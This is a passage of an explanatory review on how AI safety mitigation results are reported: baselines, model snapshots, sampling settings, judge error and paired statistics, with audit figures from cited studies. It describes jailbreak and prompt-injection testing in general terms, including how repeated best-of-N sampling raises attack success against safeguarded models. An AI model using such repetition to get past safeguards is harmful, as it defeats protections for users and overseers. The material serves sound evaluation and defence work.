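# Missing baselines in published AI safety mitigation results

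## What a mitigation result claims and what it must state

In AI safety, a mitigation is a change that developers make to a language model, or to the system around it, to reduce harmful behaviour. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the harmful behaviour is usually helping with something dangerous or illegal, such as making a weapon or running a fraud. Researchers who propose a mitigation normally publish the share of harmful requests that still produce a harmful answer with the mitigation in place. To judge how much the mitigation helped, a reader also needs the pre-mitigation baseline, which is the result of the same test on the same model without the mitigation. Without that baseline, the reader can't tell whether a low rate of harmful answers is due to the mitigation or to a model that was already hard to misuse.

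The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, says that limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is a key challenge for policymakers. It adds that AI developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards.

### Four kinds of mitigation

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that the model declines harmful requests. Developers train the model on example refusals, human ratings of answers, or attacks it should learn to resist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates training against attacks as effective, but with persistent robustness problems.

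Unlearning also changes the weights, with the aim of removing particular data, knowledge or abilities. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word for cases where the altered model should be nearly indistinguishable from a reference model retrained without the data in question. Much safety work called unlearning has a looser goal, such as lowering scores on questions about biological or chemical weapons.

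In steering, the developer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Activations are the intermediate values the model uses to compute its next word. Researchers often obtain the vector by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting examples. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a vector that works on some inputs may have a weaker or even opposite effect on others.

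A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, and jailbreak defences are countermeasures placed around the model. Input filters screen requests, output filters screen answers, and changes to the prompt add safety instructions or rewrite what the user typed. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 such defences, alone and in combination.

### How a test runs

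Most tests of these methods follow the same steps. Researchers start with a set of harmful goals, such as the commonly used JBB-Behaviors, which has 100. They send each goal to the model, either in plain words or transformed by an attack, for example into a role-play or code-completion task. The model generates one or more responses, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of goals with at least one response judged harmful. It counts goals rather than attacks, so a goal that takes fifty attempts to achieve counts once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this makes the name misleading.

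Researchers obtain the pre-mitigation baseline by running the whole procedure again with the mitigation removed and everything else unchanged. But "baseline" has other meanings in the same literature. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use it for harmful prompts without an attack. Across eight models, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% on those prompts to 18.65% under attack. The difference measures the effect of the attacks on the models as released, not the effect of the models' safety training. Luo and Han use "baseline" for the plain harmful request when they compare attacks, and for the model with no defence when they compare defences. A reader who finds a row labelled "baseline" therefore has to check whether the attack or the defence was removed.

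"The same model" can also be ambiguous, because one product name may cover several snapshots, which are fixed, identifiable versions of a model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a model called chat-latest, which the company updated four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. Someone who tested it in September and repeated the test in December would have reached a different model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each full model ID stands for one unchanging set of weights, but some of the company's earlier models also have short aliases that point to the most recent dated version.

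Anthropic warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its ID and weights stay the same, occasionally with small differences in behaviour. Safety classifiers are themselves jailbreak defences, so a test of a hosted model needs a date as well as the model ID. In another area, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two models on 25 September 2026 without renaming them, and advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

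At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one. Sampling settings control that choice. Temperature controls how often the model picks an unlikely token, top-k and top-p restrict the choice to the likeliest candidates, and a seed fixes the random numbers so that someone else can repeat the draw. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) states the full settings for two of its models in one short list: temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9, a repeat penalty of 1.1, a context length of 2,048 tokens and seed 0.

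These settings include the number of responses per goal. A one-shot rate comes from one response for each goal, whereas a best-of-K rate counts a goal as met if any of K responses succeeds. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, with no defence in place. They met 58% of the goals within 5 tries, 83% within 15, and 98% within 80. All three figures are valid baselines for the same model, but a rate measured with a defence should be compared only with the baseline that used the same number of tries.

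Authors cannot always choose the sampling settings. OpenAI does not accept custom temperature or top-p values for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.8 changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention similar errors for Claude Haiku 5.5. A paper on such a model can still state that the provider fixed the settings and report how many responses the authors sampled.

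Judges use different criteria. Nguyen and colleagues compare a keyword rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, with a classifier trained on human preferences and a large model that follows written scoring instructions. Some authors check their judge against people. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the judge, a language model, sorted 120 test responses into refusals and compliant answers with 98.33% accuracy. For *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), three annotators reviewed part of the judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. The same judge has to be used with and without the mitigation, or the change in the rate will include the difference between two judges.

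A low attack success rate can also come with over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Researchers therefore add prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures over-refusal by the share of compliant answers. The baseline matters here too. Luo and Han gave 250 harmless prompts to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither model's setup rejected any prompts without added defences, but between 1.2% and 8.0% were rejected with them. Because the baseline was zero, those rejections can be attributed to the added defences.

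Steering has side effects, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites studies that found less coherent text and lost capability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compares scores on two general knowledge benchmarks with a no-steering baseline and finds changes typically below five percent. Without that baseline, a reader could not tell whether a low score came from steering or from the ordinary weakness of a small model.

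### Four successes in a hundred

Suppose a paper reports that 4 of 100 harmful prompts succeed against a model with the paper's defence. If 80 succeeded without the defence, it greatly reduced the success rate. If only 5 did, the improvement is one prompt, and a second run of the undefended model could easily have produced 4 by chance. The Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a count, runs from about 1.6% to 9.8% for 4 successes in 100, which easily includes 5%. With a baseline of 5, readers therefore cannot conclude that the defence had any effect. They also cannot conclude that it is useless, because there were so few successful prompts for it to prevent.

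Both situations occur with real models. Luo and Han sent the same 100 goals in plain words to six models with no added defence, and allowed up to 15 tries per goal:

| Model | Goals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 22% |
| Llama 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% |

An attack success rate of 4% with a defence in place would indicate a large effect on Vicuna but no demonstrable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The baseline also depends on the attack. A stronger attack with 36 tries per goal succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 on 60% of the goals, which would leave room for a defence to show a large reduction.

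Luo and Han chose Vicuna and GPT-3.5 for their comparison of defences, partly because of those high starting rates. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, the attacks had almost never worked, which left "limited baseline signal". Effects are visible on the models they chose, but those models are older and weaker. Luo and Han later tried their recommended combinations on two newer small models.

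"Undefended" is a relative term. Most of the models in the table already had some safety training before anyone added a filter, so their figures are baselines for filters and prompt changes, but not for refusal training, which needs figures from the model before that training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides such a baseline by reporting attack success and harmless-refusal rates for the same models with and without fine-tuning.

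### Level claims and effect claims

A paper that reports a number like 4% may be making a level claim, about how often a system fails, or an effect claim, about how much a mitigation changed the failure rate. Someone deciding whether to release a system mostly needs the level, while someone choosing between mitigations, or deciding whether to use one at all, needs the effect.

The difference matters because the two claims can be refuted in different ways. A claim is falsifiable if some test result would show it is wrong. "Fewer than 1% of harmful prompts succeed under this test" is falsifiable without a baseline, because anyone with access to the same system can run the test, and 50 successes in 1,000 prompts would refute the claim.

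No result from the defended model alone can contradict the claim "Our method reduces harm." A harm rate of 4% with the method in place is consistent with the claim, but so is a rate of 40%, since the undefended rate might have been 80%. If a paper reports that the rate fell from 80% to 4% on a named model snapshot, another team can run the undefended model, find a rate of 6%, and show that the claimed reduction did not happen.

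If a paper adds a filter to a model with public weights and names the snapshot, anyone with the hardware can measure a missing baseline. This is rarely possible with a commercial model, because outsiders cannot remove its safety training or switch off the company's own filters. For those safeguards, usually only the company can supply the baseline.

A baseline does not settle every question about a mitigation. Chouldechova and colleagues compare mitigation results with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The higher survival rate describes the patients in the trial, and even this comparison requires a control group. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, and calling it superior is an evaluation that also depends on side effects and cost. Published claims about mitigations likewise go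 from results on 100 goals to conclusions about harmful requests in general, and from fewer harmful answers to "safer".

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) makes a related point from biochemistry. If treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones, the treatment may have slowed the protein's production or sped up its breakdown. The experiment has a control, but it measures only the amount of protein, so it can't distinguish between the two. Unlearning results can be misread in the same way. A fall in correct answers to weapons questions, even against a proper baseline, shows only that the model answers fewer of them correctly under those prompts, and the knowledge may still be there. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that reported outcomes depend in part on the tests researchers use to recover what the model was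 supposed to lose.

### What a reader needs from the paper

Four items, which are also the columns of the tables for the individual subfields, decide whether a reader can check an effect claim:

- The baseline on the same model, from the same test with the mitigation removed. Unlearning and steering often need a further comparison as well, with a retrained reference or with a control direction, a steering vector that lacks the intended meaning.
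- The exact snapshot. For a model with public weights this is the name and revision of the released file, and for a hosted model the full model ID and the dates of the test.
- The sampling settings, including the number of responses per goal, or a statement that the provider fixed them.
- Uncertainty or repeated runs. *Breaking the Assumptions* gives Wilson intervals and names the statistical test behind each inference; results from several seeds would also do.

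An item counts as reported wherever it appears, including in an appendix or released code, because someone can still rerun the test if the temperature appears only in a configuration file. The list omits the judge because what matters there is mostly the judge's accuracy, which a yes-or-no entry cannot record.

Authors sometimes have good reasons to withhold material. Maple and colleagues do not publish their attack prompts, because attackers could reuse them and developers could tune models to pass them. They keep the records for authorised auditors instead. This limits what outsiders can repeat, but authors can still state a baseline, a model version, a temperature and a confidence interval without publishing the attack prompts.

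## When before and after rates can be compared

A paper can report a baseline, a snapshot, the sampling settings and a confidence interval, and still compare two rates that measure different things. Suppose a clinical trial compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Whatever the treatment, more patients survive two years than three, so the new one could look better even if it did nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to argue that comparisons of attack success rates often have the same flaw, which a larger sample or a significance test can't fix.

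### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate on one set of prompts estimates the probability that an attacker with a certain kind of goal would succeed against the system under stated conditions. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an estimand.

Three choices determine the probability that a rate estimates. The first is the population of goals that the test prompts represent. The second is the success criterion, a precise rule for what makes a response harmful, which the judge then applies more or less accurately. The third is the test conditions, which include the model's settings, the attacker's resources, the number of tries, and how several tries combine into one verdict per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues call these choices together a probabilistic threat model, and recommend that researchers state it explicitly so that readers know what a rate measures.

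Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to measure) would support the claim if their exact values were known. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that the reported rates accurately measure the estimands. A precise definition does not guarantee either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a researcher could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". That rate would be easy to measure exactly but would have nothing to do with safety.

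The before and after estimands should differ only in whether the mitigation is present. Using the same prompts for both helps, but the prompts also have to represent harmful requests. Chu and colleagues (2024) published a set of 160 prompts and reported one-shot attack success rates on it from 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. On a set like this, a defence that made the model refuse harmless questions would lower the attack success rate, so over-refusal would look like a safety gain. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that a compliant answer to each prompt would meet the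 success criterion.

Running the same test before and after a mitigation can also mislead. If developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and include the test prompts in the training data, the second result may show only that the model learned to refuse those prompts. Its behaviour on other harmful requests might not have changed.

### One response or the best of fifty

The number of responses per goal changes the estimand. Suppose that each time a model answers a certain prompt, it has a probability p of giving a harmful response, and that the responses are independent. One response is harmless with probability 1 − p, and K responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one is harmful is therefore:

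1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.02 for every prompt, the one-shot rate is 2% and the best-of-50 rate is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If a paper compared the undefended model's best-of-50 rate with the defended model's one-shot rate, a defence with no effect would appear to cut the rate from 64% to 2%. If the two kinds of rate were swapped, the same defence would appear to make the model far more dangerous.

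Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the number of attempts can affect a comparison. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card, Anthropic's published document about the model's testing, for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of 21.5 percentage points. Comparing 57.1% with the single-attempt baseline would wrongly suggest that the safeguards had tripled the success rate.

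Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison of two attacks had given one of them far more attempts per prompt. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an existing one. They drew 392 responses per prompt with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but drew only one response per prompt with the existing method. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 draws about 98% of the time. The figures therefore can't show which method is more effective.

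Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to separate the effect of repeated draws from that of the sampling settings. They used the same 100 prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt at each of Huang and colleagues' 49 settings. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts and raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but even a small chance of success on each draw becomes a large chance of at least one success in 49 draws.

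Chouldechova and colleagues then tried the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues, who had published a one-shot baseline of 31% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With the prompts unmodified, a temperature of 2.0 and 50 responses to each prompt, the best-of-50 rate was 83%. The best attack in Chu and colleagues' paper reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new attack should show that the attack beats plain repetition.

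The gap between 31% and 83% may reflect more than repeated sampling. A temperature of 2.0 is very high, and the two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses. It is also unclear which model they tested, because their main text names the 7-billion-parameter version and their appendix names the 13-billion one. Still, the rate rose by 52 points even though nobody changed the prompts or removed a safeguard. A paper that tested a defence with 50 responses per goal and borrowed the 31% as its baseline could make a useful defence look harmful.

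A reader usually can't convert a one-shot rate into a best-of-K rate, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. An average of 2% can arise in many ways:

| Chance of success per response | One-shot rate | Best-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 2% | 64% |
| 4% on half the prompts, zero on the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 20% on a tenth of the prompts, zero on the rest | 2% | 10% |
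| Certain on 2% of the prompts, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% |

A mitigation can also affect the two rates differently. Suppose it halves the chance of success on the third row's vulnerable prompts, from 20% to 10%. The one-shot rate falls by half, to 1%, but the best-of-50 rate stays at almost 10%, because 50 tries nearly always include a success at either probability. The mitigation therefore does almost nothing against someone who keeps trying. A paper that gives only one of these rates, even with a proper baseline, supports a claim about the mitigation's effect only for that number of tries.

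Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate an attack's success rate at many tries from a smaller test. They assume that the chances of success across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unmet after N tries then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a depends on how many prompts have a chance close to zero. With 100 tries per prompt, they predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack succeeded less often than another on the first try but overtook it by the 15th. The method requires the number of successes on each prompt, which a reader can't recover from a single published percentage, and the fitted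 curve applies only to the combination of prompts, attack, model and judge that produced it.

### Judges that err differently before and after

So far the calculations have assumed a perfect judge. Real judges make two kinds of error, which researchers describe with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly marks as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. If α is the true share of harmful responses, a one-shot test will on average report:

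measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, so α is 0.10. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 marks 90 of those 100 as harmful. If its FPR is 0.20, it also marks 180 of the 900 harmless responses, and the measured rate is 27%. Now suppose developers add a mitigation that prevents no harmful responses but changes the model's style, for example from long discussions of the topic to short refusals. If the judge wrongly marks fewer responses in the new style and its FPR falls to 0.05, it marks 90 harmful and 45 harmless responses. The measured rate halves to 13.5%, although the true rate is still 10%.

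There is some evidence that judges depend on style in this way. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite responses in different styles while keeping their content. People gave the rewritten responses almost exactly the same labels, but one judge missed 36% of the harmful responses instead of 12% when they were rewritten as stories. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the response. Neither result comes from comparing the same model with and without a defence, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists defences among the things it did not test.

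A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different measured rates of harmful responses when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% if the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers measure and report the judge's performance separately for each system, which for a mitigation means with and without it.

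If TPR and FPR stay the same, the error is less serious. Subtracting the rate after the mitigation from the rate before it gives:

measured reduction = (TPR − FPR) × true reduction

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.7. A true fall from 40% to 10% is then measured as a fall from 48% to 27%, or 21 points instead of 30. The measured change is in the right direction but understates the mitigation's effect, and even a perfect mitigation could not bring the measured rate below 20%. A smaller gap between TPR and FPR also makes a real difference harder to detect, as the experiments in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) confirm.

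When the judge's error rates change, the measured difference has a second component. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that this component can reverse the sign of the comparison if large enough. For example, suppose a defence halves the true rate from 20% to 10%, while the judge's TPR stays at 0.9 and its FPR rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The measured rate then rises from 22% to 27%.

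Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, with people labelling a sample of responses to estimate the two error rates. In the example above where the measured rate fell from 27% to 13.5%, the correction gives 10% both before and after, provided it uses the right error rates for each.

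Estimating the judge's error rates only on the undefended model and using them for both models saves labelling time, but it can give wrong results. In the same example, it would give the defended model an estimated true rate of about −9%, which is impossible. Li proves that reusing the old error rates removes the shrinkage but divides the error from the judge's changed behaviour by TPR − FPR, which makes that error larger. In Li's tests of coding agents, judges' error rates differed between versions, and reusing the old ones raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, even with fresh labels.

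Repeated sampling increases the effect of false positives on the measured rate. If a model never gives a harmful response but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as harmful, and these mistakes are independent, about 39% of goals will count as met after 50 tries. In practice the mistakes probably cluster on certain prompts, which would reduce the inflation. False positives could still account for part of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured on Llama 2. Text sampled at a temperature of 2.0 is often incoherent, and Huang and colleagues found that their judge sometimes marked responses with no words as harmful.

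### Testing the same prompts twice

Even with matching conditions and an accurate judge, a difference between two rates may be due to chance. Testing the same prompts before and after the mitigation makes the estimate of the difference more precise. Wang (2025) explains this with school exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second student may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the second student is better.

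The calculation is in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by Miller (2024). The standard error of a rate measures how much it would typically vary between repeated tests. For two separate samples of prompts, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of the two squared standard errors:

SE(difference)² = SE(before)² + SE(after)²

When both tests use the same prompts, researchers can subtract 2 × r × SE(before) × SE(after) from the sum of the two squared standard errors, where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. The correlation is usually positive, because some prompts tend to succeed in both tests and others tend to fail in both. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, the squared standard error of the difference falls by half.

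As an illustration, suppose 100 prompts are tested with one response each, and 20 succeed without a defence and 12 with it:

| | Succeeds with the defence | Fails with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the defence | 10 | 10 |
| Fails without the defence | 2 | 78 |

Someone who sees only the totals of 20 and 12 has to treat them as separate samples. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is then about −2 to 18 points, which includes zero. The results for each prompt show that ten goals stopped succeeding and only two started to, which gives a paired interval of about 1 to 15 points and excludes zero. Pairing matters most for modest effects like this one. Either calculation will detect the effect of a defence that cuts the rate from 80% to 4%.

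Researchers can improve precision further by averaging several responses per prompt. The average of 50 responses estimates the one-shot rate, not the best-of-50 rate, with less random variation than a single response. For HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models with scores around 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable with an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain on safety tests may differ. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation, because this can change the average score.

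Researchers can test the same model twice to see how much its results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which no true difference exists. For a mitigation paper, this would mean running the undefended model twice and comparing the baselines. If they differ by five points, a five-point improvement is weak evidence that the defence works.

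Pairing does not correct for a biased judge or a mismatch in the number of tries. In the example where the measured rate fell from 27% to 13.5% with no true change, more prompts and a paired test would only make readers more confident in an improvement that did not happen.

A baseline copied from another paper usually cannot be paired with the new results, because the other paper gives only a total, not the result for each prompt. Miller notes that two separately reported scores can still be compared if both have standard errors, but only with the less precise unpaired test. In the table above, an author who copied the 20% from another paper could not have shown that the defence had any effect. A copied baseline also reflects the other paper's judge, settings, test date and number of tries, and a confidence interval does not cover errors from those differences. If the individual responses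 are available, a researcher could score them again with the new judge and pair the results, though any difference in model version or sampling would remain.

The formulas don't show how often published papers make these mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the literature they reviewed frequently defined attack success rates ambiguously, and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation, but they don't count the cases. Their main examples come from well-known comparisons of attacks, not from a representative sample of mitigation papers. They also say that mismatches are often impossible to correct afterwards unless researchers logged their data in great detail. For their own case study, they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were insufficient.

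## Counts of missing details in published papers

No published audit appears to count how many papers on refusal training, unlearning, steering and jailbreak defences lack a pre-mitigation baseline, or how many leave out the sampling settings. The closest are three studies from 2025 and 2026. One covers model details in security research, another covers test dates and settings in applied research such as medicine, and the third is a pilot covering general research practice in ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Papers in all three samples often lacked details that a reader would need, but the percentages cannot substitute for a count of missing baselines and sampling settings in mitigation papers.

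### Model versions

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers for nine common problems in security research that studies or uses language models. The papers came from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. The most common problem, which the study calls model ambiguity, was giving too little detail to identify the model exactly. It affected 53 papers (73.6%) throughout and some of the models in another 9 (12.5%), so at most 10 papers gave enough detail about every model. None of the 62 affected papers discussed the problem.

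The team tried to include every eligible paper from the eight conferences, so the figure of 53 out of 72 has no sampling error for those conferences. A 95% interval matters only for generalising to similar papers elsewhere. It runs from about 62% to 82% if the 72 papers are treated as a random sample of a larger literature.

Two reviewers from a team of 15 read each paper separately and then discussed their differences. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for model ambiguity, compared with an average of 0.55 across all nine problems, so the model ambiguity count is one of the team's more reliable counts.

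The reviewers counted a paper as fully ambiguous if it lacked any relevant detail: the model ID, the snapshot of a hosted model, the revision of a downloaded one, or the quantization level (the reduced numerical precision at which many people run open models). For hosted models, authors also had to state whether they used the programming interface or the website. A paper that gave the exact file of an open model but not its quantization would therefore be among the 53, so 73.6% is not the share of papers that failed to name a snapshot. The team had some reason to be strict, since attack success rates in its own experiments varied with both snapshot and quantization.

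Of the 72 papers, 38 study the security or safety of language models themselves. The other 34 use the models for security work, such as finding bugs in software. Evertz and colleagues do not give a separate count of model ambiguity for the 38, and they deliberately avoid linking problems to named papers. However, at least 19 of the 38, or half, lacked sufficient model details, because 53 of the 72 papers did and at most 34 of those could be from the other group.

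Most of the 38 papers are not about mitigations either. Going by their titles, many present attacks, some are about detecting phishing or hate speech, and none is about unlearning or steering.

A much larger audit also found vague model names. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a catalogue of academic work and found 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluate language models on applied tasks, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. In 995 of the papers from 2025 and 2026, the most capable model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest referred to "ChatGPT" without a version, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume which model was meant. They took the names from titles and abstracts, so some papers may give the version in the full text.

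Other counts look far better. A 2025 review by Ko and colleagues, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 96.9% of 159 medical studies in leading journals reported the model version. The figure for security papers probably differs largely because the two teams accepted different things as a version. Evertz and colleagues give "GPT-4" as an example of an insufficient name.

### Dates, settings and judges

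Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of their papers. Of the 4,757 from which they could extract the relevant information, 877 (18.4%) stated when the authors had tested the model. Papers that gave only a substitute, such as the submission date or the model's release date, did not count. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding, and they found no evidence that it changed from year to year. Mitigation research may have reporting habits closer to those of coding research than of medicine, but nobody seems to have checked.

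They also checked whether papers reported the use of a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Among the 524 full texts on models with such a mode, 111 (21.2%) reported whether it was on. In abstracts the figure was 2.2%. Reasoning before answering could easily affect how a model handles a harmful request, so a mitigation paper's experiments may be impossible to repeat if it omits this detail.

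Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every configuration item that applied to their model. This figure makes reporting look worse than it is, because a paper had to report up to six items to be counted, including prompting strategy, tool use and reasoning mode. If papers reported each of six items half the time, independently of the others, only 1.6% would report all six. The rates for single items are more informative and ranged from 71.9% for prompting strategy to 5.6% for tool use.

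Temperature is not one of the six items. Gringras and Salahshoor write that temperature and sampling settings are "reported consistently", but their main text gives no percentage. They also warn that top-p, seeds and the choice of judge can affect results in ways their disclosure rates don't cover. The nearest figure for sampling is again from Ko and colleagues, who found that 15.1% of the medical studies reported how they handled stochasticity, the random variation in a model's answers.

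With several thousand papers, chance would move the 18.4% by only about one percentage point. But the figure covers only applied research with an accessible PDF, and half of those papers are medical. Most such studies test how well a model performs a task, such as answering clinical questions, and involve no mitigation. They can omit a date or a setting, as mitigation papers can, but they have no pre-mitigation baseline to omit.

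This audit also used language models to read the papers, because there were too many for people to read. One check compared the extraction model with human coders at marking abstracts whose conclusions were about AI in general rather than a particular model. The extraction model marked about three-quarters of the abstracts that people had marked, and left about 95% of the others unmarked. The check did not cover test dates or reasoning modes, which may be easier or harder to find.

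Evertz and colleagues searched the 72 security papers for language-model labels that nobody had checked, including judges' verdicts on whether a jailbreak had worked. They found the problem throughout 8 papers, in parts of 6 more, and probably in one other. Nine of these 15 papers discussed it. Authors seem more aware that a judge can be wrong than that a model name can be ambiguous.

### Baselines and complete reporting

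Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is closer to the right subject but has far less data. Navaie coded ten alignment papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and gave each a yes or no on five markers:

| Marker | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2% to 40% |
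| Independent verification | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| Explicit residual risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2% to 40% |

The markers' names can be misleading. A paper met the residual-risk marker if it had a substantive limitations section, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar. It did not need confidence intervals or repeated runs.

The article does not define complete reporting and leaves the details to a codebook registered elsewhere. The closest item in its scoring scheme covers whether authors reported failures and null results alongside successes, and whether they fixed their main outcomes in advance. If complete reporting means something similar, a paper could pass or fail whether or not it has a matched baseline. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the share of papers that report a baseline, a snapshot and sampling settings.

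None of the ten papers cited independent verification of its central claim, which meant a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (an organised attempt to break the system). Navaie argues that the upper limit of 28% is enough to show that the practice is not common. This is a fair reading if the ten papers are typical, though 28% would still be more than one paper in four. A more serious problem is that a paper usually can't cite a replication of a new result, because other teams have not yet had the chance to attempt one. Searching later papers for attempts to repeat each result would be a better test.

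The result for worst-case testing depended heavily on which papers were chosen. All three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation met this marker, as did the one on robustness. The four papers on training models with human feedback and the two on the internal workings of models did not. The 40% therefore reflects the share of red-teaming and robustness papers in the pilot, and a different mix would have given a different figure. An overall rate of missing baselines in mitigation papers would also depend on the mix if, for example, papers on jailbreak defences and unlearning omitted baselines at different rates.

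Navaie's article also has the only score with criteria that explicitly include baselines. In a separate exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers on eight principles, from 0 (absent) to 2 (met). They included the papers on InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, two methods for training models to behave as intended. One principle was that claims should be proportionate to evidence. To score 2 on it, a paper needed clear baselines that matched its claims, enough experimental detail and some test of robustness. A paper scored 1 if it had numerical results but left something unclear, such as the baselines. The average score for this principle was 1 in all four research areas.

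This could mean that baselines were often unclear, but a paper with an excellent baseline and no robustness test would also have scored 1. Navaie chose the eight papers as illustrations, not at random. A second person scored only three of them and agreed on 83% of the individual scores. Navaie presents the exercise as a test of whether the scoring scheme is usable, and it can't support a claim about the field.

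### An audit that would answer the question

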